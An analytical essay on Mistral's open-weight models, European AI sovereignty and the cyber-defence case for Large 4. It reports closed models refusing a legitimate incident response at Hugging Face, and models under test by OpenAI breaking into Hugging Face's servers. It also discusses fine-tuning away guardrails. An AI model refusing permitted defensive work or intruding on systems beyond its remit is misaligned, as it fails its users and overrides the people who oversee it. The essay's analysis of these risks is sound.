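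1. Businesses and governments will depend on AI for essential work. Mistral already spends the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on it, and Mensch expects all of Europe to do so within three or four years.
2. Without European alternatives, a few foreign companies will supply nearly all of it.
3. Such a supplier can cut off access, see its customers' data, decide how the model answers, and raise its prices once customers can no longer leave.

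Therefore Europeans need models they can hold, from suppliers over whom they have some influence.

The benefit of open weights depends on where the customer runs them. Many customers pay a hosting company to run a model for them, even when its weights are public.

| | Closed model | Open weights on the customer's own machines | Open weights on a host's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off? | the maker, or its government | nobody outside | the host, but the customer can move to another |
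| Who can see the data? | the maker | nobody outside | the host |
| Who sets its values? | the maker | the maker at first, then the customer through fine-tuning | the same, if the host allows fine-tuning |
| Who can raise the price? | the maker | suppliers of chips and electricity | the host, within what rival hosts charge |

Mistral launched Large 3 on its own service and on those of Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and several smaller companies, so if Mistral doubled its price, a customer could buy the same model from another provider. Mensch told the inquiry that AI companies accept losses early because they can raise prices and margins once they have captured the market. Raising prices is harder when competitors can sell an identical product.

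In a LinkedIn post in July 2026, Mistral's chief executive warned that providers of closed models were forcing customers to let them retain data, and that this gave the providers "immense leverage". He added that some had a record of using what they learned to target their most successful customers. Stan (2026) noted in *Mistral CEO* that he offered no evidence for this last claim and that the post also promoted Mistral's own products. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave companies a similar warning the same month.

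A company that connects a closed model to its internal documents has to send some of them to the model's maker, which puts its secrets at risk even if the maker has no bad intentions. Customers of Mistral's hosted service also send their documents to Mistral, which listed its users' conversations among the training data for Large 3. Publishing the weights protects a company's secrets only if the company runs the model itself or uses a host it trusts more than the maker.

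Mensch told deputies that every model has "a certain politics" and that Europe would otherwise import American and Chinese biases. A customer can change some of these biases by fine-tuning, but still starts from the maker's model. Holding the weights also frees a customer from the maker's rules about use. Mensch said that Mistral claims no right to oversee what the French armed forces do with its products, because they have a democratic legitimacy it lacks. Mistral could not enforce rules about use anyway if the army runs the model on its own computers.

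Much of Mensch's testimony was about his worry that Europe would send about €1 trillion a year abroad for AI, which foreign companies would reinvest in research elsewhere. Open weights cannot fix that, and a company that downloads Large 3 and runs it alone pays Mistral nothing. To keep the money in Europe, he wanted public spending to support European technology and wanted European firms to get the electricity for new data centres. Those are arguments for buying from Mistral, and they would apply equally if all its models were closed.

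### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

A month after the hearing, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. Nolan reported that European companies and governments had been trying to get access to one of them, Mythos, because it could find weaknesses in software. Mensch called the episode "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about".

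He was right about the danger. Anthropic had not chosen to stop serving its customers, who had done nothing wrong. No contract could have protected them, but downloaded weights would have kept working.

But nobody could download anything as capable as Mythos. Nolan reported in August that Mistral's models were not competitive with the leading American systems or with some Chinese ones, and that on some benchmarks Large 3 performed about as well as OpenAI's models had a year and a half earlier. The gap had been smaller in 2024. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* gives Large 2 a score of 126 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 130 for an Anthropic model released a month earlier.

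Suppose a closed model saves a company 100 hours of work a week and an open one saves 70, but the closed model is unavailable for three weeks of the year.

| | Hours saved in the year |
|---|---|
| Open model only | 3,640 |
| Closed model only | 4,900 |
| Closed model, with the open one as a backup | 5,110 |

The company would do better with the open model alone only if the closed one were unavailable for more than fifteen weeks. On these numbers, the June episode justifies keeping an open model ready but not relying on it exclusively. Companies seem to have reached the same conclusion, since Nolan found them moving faster towards systems that let them swap models. An army or a hospital might decide differently, because it could lose far more than hours in three weeks without a working system, and switching in an emergency is itself risky.

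Mensch pledged in June that Mistral's upcoming models would be open-weight. Mistral had begun returning to open flagships before the withdrawal, with Large 3 in December and Medium 3.5 in April.

### Mistral's own dependence

Isabelle Rauch, the deputy who presided over the hearing, asked how France and Europe could secure their digital sovereignty. Mensch reframed the question as whether Europe could compete without depending on non-European companies, and said it obviously could not. He defined sovereignty as having enough weight in the supply chain to bargain, which is a sensible definition and a more modest one than "vassal state" suggests.

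Mistral depends on US firms most for chips. It trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, and Nvidia's engineers helped make the model run efficiently. Timothée Lacroix told Nolan that Mistral had built its own computing capacity to avoid relying on one provider, but all that capacity uses Nvidia hardware. The US government can restrict exports of chips as well as access to models. A ban on chip exports would take effect more slowly than a ban on model access, because chips already in a French data centre would keep working, but Mistral could not replace them or add more.

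Mensch told TIME in 2024 that Mistral was "cloud independent by design". At the time it used Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, which protected it from a dispute with any one of them. But all four are American, so Mistral was still exposed to interference by the US government. It has since begun building data centres in France and Sweden, which reduces that risk.

In July 2026 Mistral and Microsoft signed a further agreement, worth several billion dollars. Microsoft will use part of Mistral's new European computing capacity, and it added Medium 3.5 to its own services. Microsoft, whose computers Mistral had needed in 2024, is now paying to use Mistral's, which gives Mistral more of the bargaining weight Mensch described. But some of that capacity will now serve an American company, two months after Mensch warned deputies that American companies were about to monopolise Europe's spare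 electricity.

American investors are a smaller concern. Mensch said that venture capital funds held less than 30% of Mistral, that he would gladly have taken European ones if there had been any, and that part of the profit would therefore go to the United States. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought 11% in 2025, and Samsung took a stake in September 2026. Mensch said Mistral refuses offers to buy it. If Mistral were sold, the new owner could keep future models closed but could not take back the published ones, which is an advantage of open weights over a promise to stay independent.

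Running a large model is also expensive. Mistral 7B fits on one graphics card, but Large 3 needs eight of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips even in compressed form. Mensch told the inquiry that €10,000 a year rents about half a chip, so eight would cost roughly €160,000 a year. At launch Mistral charged $0.50 for a million tokens of input and $1.50 for a million of output. At one dollar to the euro, €160,000 would buy 80 billion tokens of each. For an organisation with 5,000 employees, that is 64,000 tokens of output per person every working day. People need far less than that from a chatbot, though agents can use that much. Most smaller organisations will find it cheaper to rent the model from a host, but the host can then see their data.

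Companies that sell chips and computing power have their own reasons to like open weights, since free models encourage customers to rent servers and buy chips. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open weights, which Nvidia, Amazon and more than 200 other companies signed (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). If open weights become dominant, power may move from the companies that make models to those that own the hardware, the largest of which are also American.

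### Chinese open weights

A European bank that wants to escape American control can also download a Chinese model. If it runs DeepSeek on its own servers, nobody in China can switch the model off, read the bank's data or raise the price. On three of the four kinds of control, the bank is as independent as it would be with Large 3. It may also get a better model, as Microsoft implied when it called Large 3 the strongest fully open model "developed outside of China".

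Mensch has described the contest in two conflicting ways. In February 2026 he said it was between open and closed systems and had nothing to do with geography, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral CEO Bets on Open-Source and Local AI*. On that view, DeepSeek is an ally whose success helps Mistral's cause. In May he described the contest to the Assembly as Europe against the United States and China. In that framing, a Chinese model is another import.

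The second view has some merit on values, because the bank would start from choices that a Chinese company made under Chinese law, and fine-tuning may not remove all of them. It also has some merit on future models, because the bank can keep the model it has but depends on DeepSeek to publish the next one, and neither the bank nor any European government has much say in that. Mistral's customers have more influence over Mistral, whose largest market is Europe. But they also had to wait during the two years when Mistral kept its best models closed or forbade businesses to run them freely.

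## Mistral Large 4 and the argument from cyber defence, October to December 2026

Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights 23 days later, on 29 October, on Hugging Face, the main download site for open models. In between, it trained the model further and had outside organisations test it. It also put forward a new safety argument: people who defend computer systems need a model that will do security work and that no supplier can take away.

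On 9 October, Le Recul, a French publication that checks AI companies' promises, complained in *Mistral Large 4* (2026) that the announcement used "open-weight" six times while Mistral's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". Mistral released the weights by its deadline, but under a narrower licence than Large 3's.

Large 4 has about a trillion weights, compared with 675 billion in Large 3. It uses only 49 billion for each token, which lowers its running cost. It accepts text and images and produces text. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*, gives the number as 4,000 and the training time as about two months.

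Three more weeks of training after the preview raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. The table compares the published version with other models available at the end of October.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | A leading open-weight rival | A leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (general ability) | 26 | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 59 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
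| FrontierCode 2.0 (code quality) | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 60.9% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |

Mistral called Large 4 the "best open-weight model for coding", and it led narrowly on two of these tests. Six days later the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 67% on Terminal-Bench.

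### The licence

Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which let anyone sell access to it. For Large 4, Mistral wrote the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its terms.

| Use | Large 3 (Apache 2.0) | Large 4 (Mistral's licence) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model inside a company | free | free |
| Fine-tune it and pass on the result | free | free |
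| Sell software with the model built into particular functions | free | free |
| Sell customers direct access to the model | free | requires a separate licence from Mistral |

A company that sells this kind of access needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use of Large 4. It is unclear whether this applies to products in which customers can type almost anything, because the licence uses the phrase "meaningful control over the inputs" without defining it. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K3 has a similar requirement, but only for companies with group revenue above $20 million. Mistral's has no such threshold, so it also applies to small European hosting firms.

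Every commercial host of Large 4 needs Mistral's consent, so customers have less protection against price rises than they had with Large 3. Few can run the model themselves, since the standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 chips. Competition from other companies' models still limits what Mistral can charge, and Mistral roughly halved its API prices between the preview and the release. An organisation with its own machines keeps nearly all the control it had with Large 3.

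### Why defenders might need open weights

Mistral argued that closed models can fail defenders in two ways. A closed provider's safety filters can block legitimate work, because someone investigating a break-in or testing their own network asks for much the same things as an intruder. The provider can also withdraw the model, or a government can make it do so. Mistral wrote that losing access in the middle of an attack "can itself become a critical security risk".

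Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, linked the second point to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. Once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access", he told Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. He added that business continuity was the most common request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare.

A July break-in at Hugging Face's servers by models that OpenAI was testing supports the first point. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

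The Hugging Face case is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders, since the staff were entitled to investigate their own servers and had little time to work around refusals. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights. A closed provider could verify its security customers and give them a version that refuses less. That would have worked for Hugging Face if someone had arranged it beforehand, whereas a team can download an open-weight model during an emergency without asking anyone. Nobody had cut off Hugging Face's access, so the case isn't evidence about the risk of a provider withdrawing a model.

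### What the 82% score measures

Mistral's most striking evidence came from the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, an independent set of tests of how well models find and fix security flaws. One test requires a model to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. The Large 4 preview scored 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because, as Mistral says, they refused the task.

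A score on such a test is the share of tasks a model attempts multiplied by the share of those it solves. A model that attempts every task and solves 82% scores 82%, while one that refuses 98 out of 100 tasks but solves 95% of those it attempts scores about 2%. The second model may well be more capable, and this is probably true of Opus 5.5, which scores more than twice as high as Large 4 on both FrontierCode and the Intelligence Index.

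The result is still useful to a company choosing a tool, because a model that refuses a job can't help with it. But it is very weak evidence of which model would be most dangerous without guardrails, or most useful to a security firm that the model's maker had approved for unrestricted access.

The same distinction applies to Mistral's guardrail figures. Mistral reported that the published model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged across three existing collections of harmful prompts. This was the highest rate it measured among open models. Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%. A business wants the model its employees use to refuse plainly malicious requests while still doing defensive work.

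Fine-tuning can remove those refusals while leaving the skill behind the 82% intact. Reproducing a flaw also involves the same work for a defender as for an attacker, so a model that does it readily for defenders will do it for some attackers too. The 96.6% measures how the model behaves when users have not modified it.

Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". But on Mistral's own chart of the full Cyber Index, Large 4 scored 51%, behind two Chinese open models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%. Beam, an American open model, scored 34%.

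Outside opinion on the model's cyber skills has been favourable so far. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) judged that Artificial Analysis's revised tests confirmed Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but showed weaknesses in programming. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company Orange, plans to examine the model in depth. In an endorsement Mistral chose to publish, the American consultancy Booz Allen said the model detected about as many flaws as other leading models on a private test. All of this concerns how useful the model is to defenders. How much it would help an attacker who had removed its guardrails is a separate question, which a high score on a defensive test gives reason to investigate.

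### What Mistral now says about risk

In 2024 Mensch said he saw no risk in publishing weights, but Mistral no longer says that about its largest model. According to *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, Mistral acknowledged at the October release that Large 4 could help people carry out real attacks. Mistral added that it had monitored requests and seen the model refuse attempts to attack live targets, and that it would keep improving the guardrails.

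Mistral also changed how it released the model. In 2023 it had posted a link to Mistral 7B without mentioning safety. This time it first offered the public a moderated service, while security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested the same model "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Franzen reports that Mistral also wanted time to finish training, so caution was not the only reason for the delay. Still, Seger and colleagues had asked developers in 2023 to assess risks before release and to keep some models closed at least initially, and Mistral did both, though only for three weeks.

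It is less clear how much the testing could have changed. On the day the preview opened, while testing was still under way, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Testers working to a fixed date can help a company improve its model, but they can stop a dangerous release only if the company is willing to miss that date.

Until 29 October Mistral could also watch for misuse and tighten the guardrails for every user at once. The improvements it has promised since then will reach a downloaded copy only if its owner installs a new version, as Cornelißen points out.

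Mistral is preparing another version for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), flaw analysis and simulated attacks. It will offer this version only to vetted corporate partners, who may test their own systems or those of owners who have explicitly agreed. This is a sensible precaution, but it is hard to reconcile with Mistral's complaint about closed providers, because Mistral too will decide who gets a less restricted model for the most sensitive work. Unlike with closed models, though, both attackers and the defenders Mistral turns down can still download and adapt the ordinary version.

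### Attackers are using open models

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

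The rise began before Mistral published Large 4, but the report is still hard to reconcile with Mensch's position in 2024. Open models now help people commit crimes, even if the crimes are familiar. The marginal risk is harder to judge. Some of the attackers were using resold access, and others would probably have done the same if nobody had published any weights, though they would have had to pay for it and risk losing it when the provider noticed.

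The finding about good practice makes open models look less dangerous, because the means of stopping most of these attacks already exist. It also makes Mistral's argument about defenders less urgent, because an organisation that is slow to install updates would gain more from installing them promptly than from running a trillion-weight model. Large 4 will matter most to the software companies and security teams that look for undiscovered flaws, and their work protects everyone who uses the software.

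### Removing the knowledge instead

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before publishing it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement, reducing it from 57.5 points to 48.

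O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had much better results with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models learned little about the missing subjects and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted the researchers' attempts to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning, through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. The main weakness was that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

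An attacker who removes a model's refusals gains access to knowledge the model already has. If the model never learned something, the attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

The two results probably differ because much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is specialised and unnecessary for most other work, while breaking into software draws on the same understanding of code as writing and repairing it. A company that wants a strong coding model will therefore also get a fairly strong hacking model, whatever it leaves out of the training data.

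Filtering would also have removed part of what Mistral was selling, since reproducing a flaw requires knowledge of how it works. The tradeoff is much better in biology, where filtering would take little away from most of Mistral's customers, who want help with code, contracts or machinery.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders can both download an open-weight model. Defenders have their own source code, can search it before they release a product, and don't have to hide their work. Attackers need only one unpatched flaw and don't have to worry about breaking the software. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low in 2024, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the tools. Publishing weights removes part of that advantage, because the maker of a closed model can give it to defenders first and keep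 restricting everyone else's access.

A head start helps defenders a lot when people install fixes quickly. In a hypothetical case, a new model can find a certain flaw in hospital software in one day, the software's maker needs five days to write a fix, and hospitals take another 20 days to install it. If attackers and the maker get the model on the same day, the attackers find the flaw on day 1 and the hospitals are safe on day 26. If the maker gets the model three weeks before the attackers do, the hospitals are safe on day 5.

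| Time hospitals take to install the fix | Days exposed, no head start | Days exposed, three-week head start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 25 | 4 |
| 90 days | 95 | 74 |

A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, which the example leaves out. The example still suggests that Mistral's preview could have been valuable if partners used it to find and repair flaws in widely used software, but that three weeks is too short to help organisations that take months to update.

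Attackers probably gained little from Large 4 in particular. They could already download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which does better on the Cyber Index and is cheaper, averaging $0.60 per task on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with $2.06 for Large 4.

Defenders could download DeepSeek's model too, but some won't run a Chinese one. Stock gave Nolan two reasons for distrusting such models: China might restrict their export in future, and someone could have altered a model to leak a company's secrets. By his own argument, export restrictions could not affect weights people already have. Leaks are a more serious worry for a security team that lets a model read all its code, although disconnecting the machine from the internet would remove much of the danger.

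A European ministry that rules out Chinese models can now run a much better model on its own computers than it could before. Criminals are unlikely to rule out Chinese models. So this release has probably helped defenders more than attackers, but only because attackers already had something at least as good. If Large 4 had been the best open model for cyber work, as Stock said it was, publishing it would also have given attackers a new capability.
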